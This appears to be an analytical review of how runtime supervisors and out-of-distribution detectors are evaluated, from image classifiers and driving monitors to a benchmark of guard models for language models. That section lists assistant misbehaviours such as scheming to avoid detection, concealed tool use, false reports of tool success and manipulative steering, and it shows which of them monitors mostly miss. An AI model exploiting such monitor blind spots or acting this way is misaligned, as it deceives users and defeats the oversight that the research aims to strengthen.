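Suppose a supervisor has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 70%. On a test set with 10,000 nominal and 1,000 OOD inputs, it raises 500 false alarms and 700 correct ones, so 58% of its alarms are correct. Now suppose there are only ten OOD inputs among the same 10,000 nominal ones. The supervisor still raises 500 false alarms but only seven correct ones, so 1.4% of its alarms are correct, and an operator has to deal with about 71 false alarms for each correct one. To make half of the alarms correct at the same detection rate, the developers would need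 to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.07%.

Standard benchmarks differ in this respect simply because their image collections differ in size. The ImageNet benchmark that Zhang and colleagues assembled has 45,000 nominal test images and two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard with 49,000 images and NINCO with 5,879. The supervisor from the example would have a precision of 94% on SSB-hard and 65% on NINCO if it caught 70% of the images in each set.

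AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on the proportion of out-of-distribution inputs in the test set. Weiss and Tonella prefer average precision, which averages precision over all detection rates and suits data in which the inputs to reject are rare. But average precision is useful for predicting an operator's experience only if that proportion is roughly the same in the test set as in deployment. A supervisor that assigns random scores would have an average precision of about 52% with SSB-hard and 12% with NINCO, so the same value can indicate a poor supervisor on one set and a good one on the other.

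The mix can also change which supervisor is preferable. Suppose a second supervisor raises alarms less readily than the one above, with a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 40%. On a test set with 10,000 inputs of each kind, the first supervisor makes 3,500 wrong decisions and the second makes 6,100. With 10,000 nominal inputs and ten OOD ones, the first makes 503 and the second makes 106. In that case the first raises 400 more false alarms and catches three more OOD inputs, so it is preferable only if a miss is more than 133 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a car on a motorway, but probably not for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

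### Findings that recur

Some findings recur across benchmarks even when the rankings change. A result that holds across many known conditions is a better basis for expectations about a new condition than a result from a single test.

One such finding is that near-OOD images are harder to detect than far-OOD ones. This generally holds in the results of Zhang and colleagues, but for ImageNet they sorted the OOD datasets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them, which partly accounts for the gap. For CIFAR-100 they sorted by content instead, and softmax confidence did slightly better on the near group, with an AUROC of 0.803 compared with 0.778 on the far group.

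The strength of ensembles is a more useful example. Weiss and Tonella recommend them to anyone with enough computing power, and note that an earlier comparison by Ovadia and colleagues also found them best. On the three tasks where Weiss and Tonella could test ensembles, the top-ranked supervisor overall was an ensemble scored by the variation ratio, which is the share of its 50 networks that disagree with the ensemble's final answer.

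Much of that lead seems to come from the threshold. The variation ratio can take only a few dozen values, and for an easy digit all the networks usually agree, which gives a score of exactly zero. With a target of 10% false alarms, the variation ratio rejected only 5% of ordinary digits, while the other ensemble scores rejected 12%. On corrupted digits, the ensemble using the variation ratio accepted 65% of inputs and classified 91% of those correctly, for an S1 of 0.76. The same ensemble using averaged confidence accepted 46% and classified 96% of those correctly, for an S1 of 0.63. The variation ratio ranked higher because it accepted more inputs, which S1 rewards. With a 1% target, both had an S1 of 0.82, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary classifier. Averaged over the three tasks, the other ensemble scores ranked about the same as plain softmax confidence.

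On CIFAR-10 the ensembles had a clearer advantage. They were more accurate classifiers (86% compared with 82%) and also rejected a somewhat larger share of their errors. This benefits the whole system, though only part of the benefit comes from better supervision.

The tests by Weiss and colleagues avoid the threshold problem because they use AUROC. An ensemble with averaged confidence beat softmax confidence in four of six comparisons, including both with corrupted images. It was marginally worse on ambiguous clothes and clearly worse when a clothes classifier received digits, at 0.64 compared with 0.73. The Mahalanobis detector beat both methods on every corrupted and invalid set. Both studies took their corrupted digits from MNIST-C, so their agreement about corruption is not fully independent. An ensemble is still a sensible first choice for a developer who can run about 20 networks,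 which Weiss and Tonella found to be enough for most scores. But its good results come mostly from corrupted versions of familiar images, and they did not always hold when the images showed something else.

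## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs prevent wrong predictions?

Most of these rankings score a supervisor on how well it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the model gets them right. Supervised accuracy and S1 take the model's wrong answers into account, but AUROC on an OOD benchmark does not. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that OOD detection is the wrong target because a supervisor exists to stop wrong predictions. According to the paper, researchers use unfamiliarity as a substitute because they assume that a network has learned exactly what its training data contain.

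### The model's scope

Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect supervisor accepts every input the model predicts correctly and rejects all others, a task Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. The inputs it should reject depend on the particular model, so they change when developers retrain the network. OOD detection has the same target for a good network and a bad one, because that target depends only on the task and the training data.

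An OOD detector that works as intended can still let wrong predictions through and discard correct ones. It should accept familiar inputs even when the model gets them wrong, such as an ordinary photograph of a frog that the classifier takes for something else. It should also reject unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right, such as a badly overexposed photograph of a cat that the classifier still recognizes.

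The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is often unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at the first step, 55.2% at the second and 37.9% at the third. The definition of OOD doesn't settle whether the first-step images are still nominal. A perfect OOD detector would reject 8,040 correct answers if the benchmark labeled all 10,000 of these images OOD, and accept 1,960 wrong ones if it labeled them nominal. A perfect error detector would reject only the 1,960 misclassified images under either label.

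Guérin and colleagues consider a stricter definition, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This removes the ambiguity, but it applies to whole sets rather than single images. It could help an operator notice a decline in accuracy over several weeks, but it doesn't help a supervisor that has to decide about one image at a time.

### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

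Guérin and colleagues measured how much the difference matters by pairing each of three nominal datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. They used two network designs on the 27 pairs, which gave 54 scenarios. Since they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that rejects exactly those images.

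In the 18 scenarios with new classes, this perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It did worse on the altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The figure for new classes depends on the mix of test images. A classifier is wrong about every image of a class it does not know, so the perfect detector catches all of those errors and misses only the ones on nominal images. If there are N images of new classes and E errors on nominal images, the share it catches is

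N / (N + E).

A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 in-distribution images. It also misclassifies every image of a class it wasn't trained on. If the test includes 10,000 of these new-class images, a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector catches 94% of all errors. If it includes only 100, the detector catches 14%. Where new classes are rare, most wrong predictions may therefore come from in-distribution inputs, and even perfect OOD detection would not prevent them.

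The choice of target also changed how real supervisors compared. Guérin and colleagues ran six of them in all 54 scenarios and tested, for each pair, whether one was consistently better. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of the model's errors but did not have the highest detection rate for OOD images. This comparison has a weakness, because Outside-the-Box has no adjustable threshold, while the other five used the threshold with the best F1 score. Developers usually cannot determine that threshold in advance.

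Developers who want a supervisor to catch errors should also fit it differently. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and developers normally fit supervisors on such images as examples of normal data. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

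*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 networks and 21 detectors, examines whether OOD detectors only find inputs that the network misclassifies. With the standard network, every detector separated OOD images from misclassified nominal images better than chance, so the detectors respond to something besides errors. But making this distinction doesn't help a system that should reject both kinds of image.

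### When unfamiliarity is the right target

A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about a picture of a frog. Guérin and colleagues accept that a model gets every input from a new class wrong. Rejecting all such inputs therefore loses no correct answers, and a benchmark of new classes fairly tests whether a supervisor stops that kind of error.

The argument for scoring by errors concerns which inputs a supervisor should reject, so it is compatible with the critique by Li and colleagues, which concerns how well a score can recognize unfamiliar inputs. A developer who wants to stop all errors still has to recognize new classes, and the classifier's confidence may not be enough to do this.

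There is also a case for rejecting some inputs that the model happens to get right. At the second brightness step, the classifier was wrong 45% of the time. An operator might reasonably distrust all its answers under those conditions, even though scoring by errors counts each correct answer rejected as a false alarm. If the only choice is to accept or reject the whole condition, rejecting is better when

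(cost of a wrong answer) / (cost of a false alarm) > a / (1 − a),

where a is the accuracy. For the images at 80.4%, a wrong answer has to be more than 4.1 times as costly as a false alarm. At 55.2%, 1.2 times is enough. The operator can make this choice without deciding whether the images are OOD.

Scoring by errors is also ambiguous, because someone has to know the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues object to OOD benchmarks by asking whether a dog in a nearly white picture is still a dog. The same question affects Ω(x), and therefore the model's scope.

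### Three checks on a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of check on a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft.

- The operating-conditions check uses position and attitude sensors. It rejects an image if the aircraft is outside a defined approach cone, for example more than 3 nautical miles away or rolled by more than 10 degrees.
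- The training-distribution check measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-error check is a version of Outside-the-Box. It compares the network's outputs for each detected runway with those for correct detections in training.

The network trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 images of 79 others. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. They measured three shares of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the supervisor rejects, residual hazard is the share that it gets wrong and the supervisor accepts, and availability cost is the share that it gets right and the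 supervisor rejects.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures and gives the error rate among accepted images only.

| Checks in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
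| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions + training distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Operating conditions + model errors | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Training distribution + model errors | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the checks complement each other, because their combined safety gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains. Together, the three checks reject about half of the errors, but they also reject 41% of all images, and a supervisor that rejected 41% at random would stop 41% of the errors. The last column shows how little the checks improve on random rejection. Random rejection would leave the error rate among accepted images at 20.2%, and the training-distribution check lowers it only to 19.9%. Adding that check to the other two reduces the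 share of accepted images from 72% to 59% without making the accepted answers more reliable.

These checks were deliberately simple, and the operating-conditions check has a separate justification because the network was not designed for use outside the approach cone. But the researchers conclude that the checks still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

The results were very different for corrupted images. The next table shows the results for medium-strength corruptions, again as shares of all images.

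| Corruption | Network wrong | Training-distribution check: errors / correct answers rejected | Model-error check: errors / correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45.1% | 44.6% / 53.7% | 12.8% / 9.0% |
| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% / 57.9% | 9.4% / 11.6% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 19.9% / 58.7% | 5.7% / 8.6% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 60.0% / 40.0% | 3.7% / 14.6% |

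The training-distribution check caught every error under defocus blur and noise, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. The check missed most errors under frosted blur, presumably because that corruption has less effect on the four properties the check measures.

The model-error check did worse than random rejection on noisy images. The network was wrong on 60% of these images, but on only a fifth of those the check rejected. One likely reason is that the check examines the outputs for each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when noise prevents the network from detecting any.

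Reading the supervised network's outputs or internal features is not always the best way for a supervisor to catch errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared two supervisors that predicted when a driving network's planned path would be inaccurate. One used the network's internal features and had an AUROC of 0.868. The other used only the car's own state, the driving command and the planned path, and had an AUROC of 0.924.

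### When a wrong prediction causes a crash

A wrong prediction may do no harm. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) distinguishes an error, a malfunction of the network, from a failure, a malfunction of the whole driving system. Stocco and colleagues judged SelfOracle by whether it predicted collisions and departures from the road, because a car can steer differently from a human driver and still stay in its lane.

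In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often an error in one part of the driving software makes a drive fail. They took 100 simulated drives that had gone well and disturbed the output of one part at a time. Shifting or resizing the boxes around detected objects by up to 10% made 3% of the drives fail. The failure rate rose to 6% with changes of up to 20%, and to 19% with changes of up to 50%. Errors of up to 1 metre in the predicted paths of other road users made 45% of the drives fail. The software can often tolerate a mistake about a distant vehicle that never comes near the car's path.

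The type of error also affects the risk of an accident. In simulations for *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), faults in recognizing objects increased the odds of an accident about fourfold, more than faults in position or timing did.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) measured both errors and failures with a full-size car. They applied 72 kinds of disturbance to recorded data from cameras and lidar (laser scanners) and measured how much the software's output changed. They then took the disturbances that ran fast enough and added them to the live sensor data while the car drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h.

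The size of the steering error was a poor predictor of whether the car would crash. Simulated raindrops produced an average squared steering error of 0.80, but the car completed its route even at the highest intensity. A filter that removes coarse detail from the image produced an error of only 0.10, but at the filter's highest intensity the car collided near the end of the route.

The lidar system showed the same mismatch. The car completed every test when laser points were randomly removed, even though the system kept only 74% of its normal detections. With impulse noise, the system kept 96%, but the car failed at every intensity. Vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections, which may have prevented the planning software from settling on a stable path. An average over separate frames barely reflects these brief gaps. Chance may explain some individual results, because the 119 drives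 were spread over dozens of disturbances.

If errors and failures differ this much, developers may prefer to train a supervisor to predict failures. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such supervisor, RiskMonitor, which estimates whether a planned path will bring the car too close to another road user. On recorded drives with one planner, its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.64 for a Monte Carlo dropout score of the planner's uncertainty. In simulated scenarios designed to be dangerous, braking whenever RiskMonitor predicted a high risk reduced the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%.

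Braking is usually the right response in scenarios like these, but false alarms matter more in ordinary traffic. On the recorded drives, if the threshold had been set to catch half of the dangerous plans, about 37% of the alarms would have been false.

### Errors also have to come from a test set

Scoring a detector by whether it catches the model's errors does not solve the sampling problem, because nobody can count errors in a condition that the test set lacks. Guérin and colleagues regard this scoring as easy, since researchers already have labelled datasets and can run the model on them. The calculation is easy, but someone still has to choose the inputs. In the runway study, the model-error check was the most selective of the three on ordinary images but worse than random on noisy ones, which a developer who tested it only on ordinary images would not have discovered. Dario and colleagues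 call for better methods of collecting data that represent the threats a system will face.

Training a supervisor on failures makes it more dependent on known conditions. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared SelfOracle with a supervisor that learns from simulated collisions and reads signals from every part of the driving software. They tested both in highway scenes where vehicles cut in and at an intersection without protected turns. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the collision-trained supervisor recognized 47% of the frames in the three seconds before a collision on the highway and 76% at the intersection, compared with 31% and 53% for SelfOracle.

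SelfOracle's advantage is that it does not need examples of collisions. When a single alarm counted as a warning, it also warned of more highway collisions than the learned supervisor did, 97% compared with 81%. When the researchers required ten alarms in a row, SelfOracle warned of only 12% and the learned supervisor of 35%. The learned supervisor had trained on other variations of the same two scenes, so we can't tell from these results which system would do better in a third scene.

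## Can deliberately withheld conditions stand in for unexpected ones?

Before deployment, the best substitute for an unexpected condition is a known one that developers withhold from the supervisor's training and tuning, such as fog for an autoencoder trained only on sunny frames. The test's value depends on how many conditions the developers withhold, how they choose them, and whether those conditions were really absent from training and tuning.

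### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, introduced an early test of this kind, called OD-test. At the time, researchers often tuned a detector on images from one OOD dataset and then measured it on the same dataset. OD-test adds a third dataset. For a softmax detector with CIFAR-10 as the nominal data, it works as follows:

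1. The researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They choose the confidence threshold that best separates other CIFAR-10 images from one outlier dataset, such as handwritten digits.
3. They keep that threshold and measure accuracy on fresh CIFAR-10 images and an equal number of images from a different outlier dataset, such as Tiny ImageNet.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for every pair of outlier datasets and average the results.

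Earlier results looked much too optimistic under this procedure. A network trained to separate nominal images from one outlier dataset did so almost perfectly, but it was right only 68% of the time on a third dataset, where guessing gives 50%. ODIN, the strongest published method at the time, still led on the larger images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. An ensemble of five networks did worse on average than comparing each image's raw pixels with those of the nearest training image.

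Part of the loss comes from the threshold. A threshold that separates photographs from handwritten digits may be wrong for separating those photographs from other photographs, even if the detector ranks both kinds of outlier well enough to have a fairly high AUROC on each.

The problem has persisted since 2018. Lee and Kang's 2026 comparison found the same kind of drop in newer detectors fitted on OOD data. Shafaei and colleagues argued that a larger outlier collection would not solve the problem, because any collection would lack something. The same limit applies to OD-test itself, whose 308 results for each method come from combinations of only nine outlier sources: seven image collections and two kinds of random noise.

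### Seven kinds of misbehaviour

Companies that offer large language models often add a guard model, a supervisor that reads each conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Outsiders can't easily test a guard model on a new kind of failure, because existing ones were trained on vast safety datasets that may already include almost anything a tester could think of.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own guard models on restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD. Its training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus about 534,000 general examples of following instructions. The unsafe conversations contain ordinary harmful answers, but the researchers left out seven kinds of failure and used them only for testing:

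- Controlling: the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.
- Extreme sycophancy: it flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- Jailbreaks: it complies with a harmful request because of the way the user has presented it.
- Scheming: its written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to avoid detection.
- Hidden tool use: it operates another program and conceals this from the user.
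- False claims about tools: for example, it reports success after a tool has returned an error.
- Insecure code: it writes programs with security flaws.

The threshold allowed a 1% false alarm rate on safe conversations of the familiar kind. The table shows the share of failures caught by a guard model based on the language model Gemma 2 9B. The last column adds two OOD detectors, described in the next subsection.

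| Kind of failure | Conversations | Guard model | With two OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 784 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |

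The paper reports an average of 38.8% for the guard model, but this includes the familiar failures. Over the seven withheld kinds alone, the average is 31.3%, and the two detectors raise it to 39.2%.

Even these averages depend on which failures the researchers withheld. On average, the guard model caught 54.0% of the four easier kinds of failure and 1.1% of the three hardest. Readers might have concluded that guard models catch about half of unforeseen failures if MOOD had contained only the easier kinds, or almost none if it had contained only the hardest. The detectors raised the average for the easier kinds to 67.8% but the average for the hardest only to 1.2%, so they helped almost only with kinds of failure that the guard model already partly caught.

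Similarity to the training data explains much of the difference. In the controlling, sycophancy and scheming categories, the users' messages came from the same source as the training conversations, and only the assistant's replies were of a new kind. The guard model caught 56.6% of these on average. In the other four categories, the users' messages were also different, and it caught 12.4%.

A larger model does not necessarily solve this. The researchers trained guard models from six base models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and none caught a measurable share of the insecure code. An ensemble of five guard models based on Gemma 2 9B caught 29.5% of the withheld kinds on average, slightly less than a single guard model, because its members gave very similar scores. Ensembles do well on corrupted images, but this one did not help with these failures.

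### Harmless novelty

One of the added detectors uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. The researchers trained a language model on safe conversations, so high perplexity suggests that a conversation is unlike the ones in its training data. The other detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations for a conversation and those for safe training conversations. Both detectors measure how unfamiliar a conversation is, and an unfamiliar conversation may be harmless.

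Feng and colleagues measured this cost with 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They also tried a third addition, a language model's stated uncertainty about whether a conversation is acceptable. The first column of figures in the table is the average over the seven withheld kinds.

| Supervisor | Withheld failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31.3% | 0.0% |
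| Guard model + stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + perplexity + Mahalanobis | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Replacing perplexity with the Mahalanobis detector caught about 2 points more of the withheld failures, but it flagged nearly every Swahili conversation. All five supervisors had the same 1% false alarm rate on familiar conversations, so a test without harmless novelty would have missed this difference. If a share h of the safe conversations in use is as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the false alarm rate with the Mahalanobis detector is

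(1 − h) × 1% + h × 98.4%.

With h at only 5%, the rate is 5.9%, almost six times the target.

The researchers then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define what is normal for the Mahalanobis detector. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and the average share of failures caught did not change. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless.

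This is encouraging, but someone first has to notice the problem and check the examples, and after that Swahili is a known condition. The next unfamiliar language may cause as many false alarms as Swahili did at first. The benchmark also has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the 20 examples made the detector more likely to accept those too.

### Was the withheld material really absent?

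A withheld condition has to be missing from all the data used to build the supervisor. The memos in the document benchmark didn't meet this requirement, because they belonged to a trained class but were counted as OOD. Feng and colleagues checked for this by asking a language model to find matches for a description of each withheld kind in samples of the data. The language model matched 93% to 100% of the test conversations to their own kind. In the guard model's training data, it found matches at a rate of 1.4% or less for five of the seven kinds, 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling.

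The researchers attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judging model. But if all the matches for controlling (7.8%) were correct, the training set would contain about 6,600 conversations of the withheld kind that the guard model caught most often. The average detection rate for the other six kinds is 22.8%. Leaks into the training data do not explain the results in general, since sycophancy had the lowest match rate (0.3%) and the second-highest detection rate.

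The researchers also compared the length and reading difficulty of conversations in the test and training sets. The two sets overlapped considerably on both measures, so a detector could not do well just by flagging long or hard-to-read conversations.

The audit could not cover the base models' original training text, which probably discusses all seven kinds. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training, and the near-zero results on three kinds support this. Earlier training may have helped with the other four, so a failure that nobody has written about could be harder to catch.

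### Does more varied training help?

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD allows, and this variety might help them recognize new ones. To test this, the researchers trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven withheld kinds of failure, evaluated it on the seventh, and repeated this for each kind.

With Gemma 2 9B, the average detection rate over the kinds left out rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, a larger gain than the OOD detectors had produced. The average rose by at least 11 percentage points with all six base models. The improvement was uneven across kinds, however, and with Gemma 2 9B the detection rate rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming but only from 0.0% to 1.9% for insecure code.

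Some of this gain may come from close similarities among the seven kinds. Adding only hidden tool use to the training data raised the detection rate for false claims about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. None of the other five kinds raised it above 2.4%. Withholding related conditions together would therefore be a better test of how a supervisor performs on something really new.

To separate the effect of variety from that of including a closely related kind of failure, the researchers trained six guard models, each with one of the other kinds added, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Together, the six caught an average of 47.0% of failures, compared with 51.8% for the single model trained on all six kinds. The two approaches performed similarly on most kinds, and the paper concludes that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

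The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model. Each of the six models had its own threshold with a 1% false alarm rate, so together they could raise false alarms on up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model was limited to 1%. At equal false alarm rates, the single model's advantage might well be larger.

### Withheld tasks, faults and objects

Studies vary greatly in how far the withheld conditions are from the training data. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) withheld whole tasks from supervisors that learn to predict when a robot arm will fail. They trained the supervisors on successful and failed attempts at seven simulated tasks, tested them on three others chosen at random, and repeated the experiment with two more random draws. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes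 accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

With one of the robot control models, a Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 67.0% on the seen tasks to 51.3% on the unseen ones, barely better than guessing. The researchers' method, which learns which moments in a failed attempt signal the failure, fell only from 85.2% to 83.4%. But on a second set of simulated tasks, the score for the researchers' method fell from 85.6% to 71.3%, while a nearest-neighbour detector's rose from 53.5% to 70.4%. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to have helped the nearest-neighbour detector, so its rise probably reflects which tasks were in each group.

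On a real robot arm, the new method reached 91.4% and 97.2% on unseen tasks. However, each test withheld one of four very similar tasks, such as putting a yellow cube into a container and doing the same with a green cube. A good result shows that the supervisor can handle a small change of task, but it is little evidence of how the supervisor would handle a new kind of failure.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) withheld every fault from the training data, fitting eight detectors on 30 normal runs of a simulated moon landing. They then tested the detectors on nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each. For each fault, the table gives the AUROC of whichever detector did best.

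| Fault | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Noisy sensor readings | 0.999 |
| Readings shuffled over time | 0.999 |
| Missing readings | 0.998 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 |
| Movements exaggerated | 0.927 |
| Engine control stuck | 0.919 |
| Movements exaggerated gradually | 0.869 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Even these figures are optimistic for an unforeseen fault, because an operator can't choose the best detector for a fault that hasn't happened yet. The detector with the best average, 0.874, compares each movement with the one that a learned model of the spacecraft predicts. It ranked faulty moments well, but its alarm threshold was so high that it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after a fault began.

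Results can also vary within one kind of fault. When Mittag and colleagues increased the severity of the exaggerated movements in five steps, the same detector's AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927. A developer who withholds a condition therefore also has to choose its severity, which can matter as much as which condition is withheld.

Withholding faults doesn't prevent other flaws in the test. Every fault began at step 166, so a detector whose scores rise late in any run would seem to recognize faults. One of the eight detectors had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared scores from before and after that step, but 0.539 when they compared faulty runs with normal runs at the same steps.

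The image dataset *ICONIC-444* offers far more withheld conditions. In one of its tasks, a classifier learns seven classes of almond, and 380 other classes of food serve as near-OOD test data, with 500 images each. An industrial sorting machine photographed all of them under the same lighting, so a detector can't separate them by image style. Another six classes are reserved for tuning.

But the builders used only objects that were small enough for the machine, clearly distinct, and available in bulk. An object that turns up in a food factory once a year would not be available in bulk. The food classes also belong to only 12 groups, and many are closely related, such as 12 types of wheat, so the 380 classes provide fewer than 380 independent tests.

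### The assumption behind the inference

Developers can use withheld conditions to predict performance on unexpected ones only if they assume that future conditions will resemble the withheld ones as much as the withheld ones resemble each other. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It means that if someone shuffled seven withheld conditions together with the next unexpected one, nobody could tell which of the eight was the unexpected one.

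Under this assumption, each of the eight conditions, the seven withheld ones and the next one, is equally likely to be the hardest. The chance that a supervisor does worse on the next condition than on all seven withheld ones is then at most one in eight. The robot study relies on a similar assumption for its guarantee about false alarms. Park and colleagues set the alarm threshold using successful attempts at familiar tasks, and they acknowledge that the guarantee holds only approximately for unseen tasks.

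There are good reasons to doubt that withheld conditions are exchangeable with unexpected ones. Researchers can withhold only conditions that they know about and can collect or generate in quantity. Developers train their models to avoid known failures, so the remaining failures may be the ones that are hard to notice. Attackers look for whatever a supervisor misses.

Withheld conditions are more plausible stand-ins for unexpected ones when they include past surprises. Two of the kinds in MOOD are linked to such surprises. OpenAI found extreme sycophancy in a model it had already released, and the controlling conversations were inspired by a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. Developers could go further by training a supervisor only on failures known before a certain date and testing it on those discovered later. Even then, the next surprises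 might not resemble the last ones, and only data from the system in use can show whether they do.

### Why seven kinds are a sample of seven

MOOD's seven withheld sets contain 10,235 conversations, so the textbook 95% margin of error for the guard model's average of 31.3% would be about 0.8 percentage points. As with NINCO's 64 categories, this margin does not account for which kinds of data were chosen.

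Let K be the number of kinds and n the number of conversations of each kind. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the true detection rates between kinds, and σ_w the standard deviation of single results within a kind. If the kinds are a random sample, the variance of the average is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/n) / K.

Testing more conversations of each kind reduces only the second term. For the guard model, σ_b is about 32 points. A single result is either a catch or a miss, so σ_w is at most 50 points. With 1,000 conversations of each kind, σ_w/√n is at most 1.6 points, which is negligible beside 32. Even with unlimited conversations, the standard error would be 32/√7, or about 12 points.

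With only seven kinds, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 29 points, so the average for kinds like these could be anywhere from 2% to 60%. A margin of 10 points would require about 40 kinds. These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers did not choose the kinds at random and the seven rates are far from normally distributed.

The gain from the two OOD detectors is uncertain for the same reason. It averages 7.9 points over the seven kinds, with a margin of 8.3. The detectors may well help, since they improved the result for six of the seven kinds, but two of those improvements were smaller than one point.

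A perfect record on seven kinds of condition would not prove much either. A supervisor that fails to reach an acceptable detection rate on a share q of all such kinds would still pass seven chosen at random with probability (1 − q)⁷. This probability is 5% when q is about 35%, so a supervisor with a perfect record could still fail on a third of all kinds. Lowering the limit on q from 35% to 5% would require 59 randomly chosen kinds without a failure.

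Deciding what counts as a separate kind also involves judgement. If hidden tool use and false claims about tools counted as one kind, the guard model's average would rise from 31.3% to 36.3%, even though the conversations would be the same. Publishing the result for each kind lets readers group the kinds differently.

### How reuse turns a withheld set into a known one

A condition stops being withheld once developers use results on it to make a decision. If they test several versions of a supervisor on the same withheld set and keep the best, the set has become tuning data, even though none of its examples entered the training data.

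In MOOD, the withheld failures may have influenced one small design choice. Feng and colleagues chose the weight of each OOD detector without using any withheld failures. But they also compared six ways of calculating the Mahalanobis distance, and the comparison they report uses the withheld kinds. Their main results use the version that did best. They give a plausible reason for preferring it, since it uses the activations at the last word, where the guard model makes its decision. They might have chosen it anyway, but some of its lead in the published comparison could be luck.

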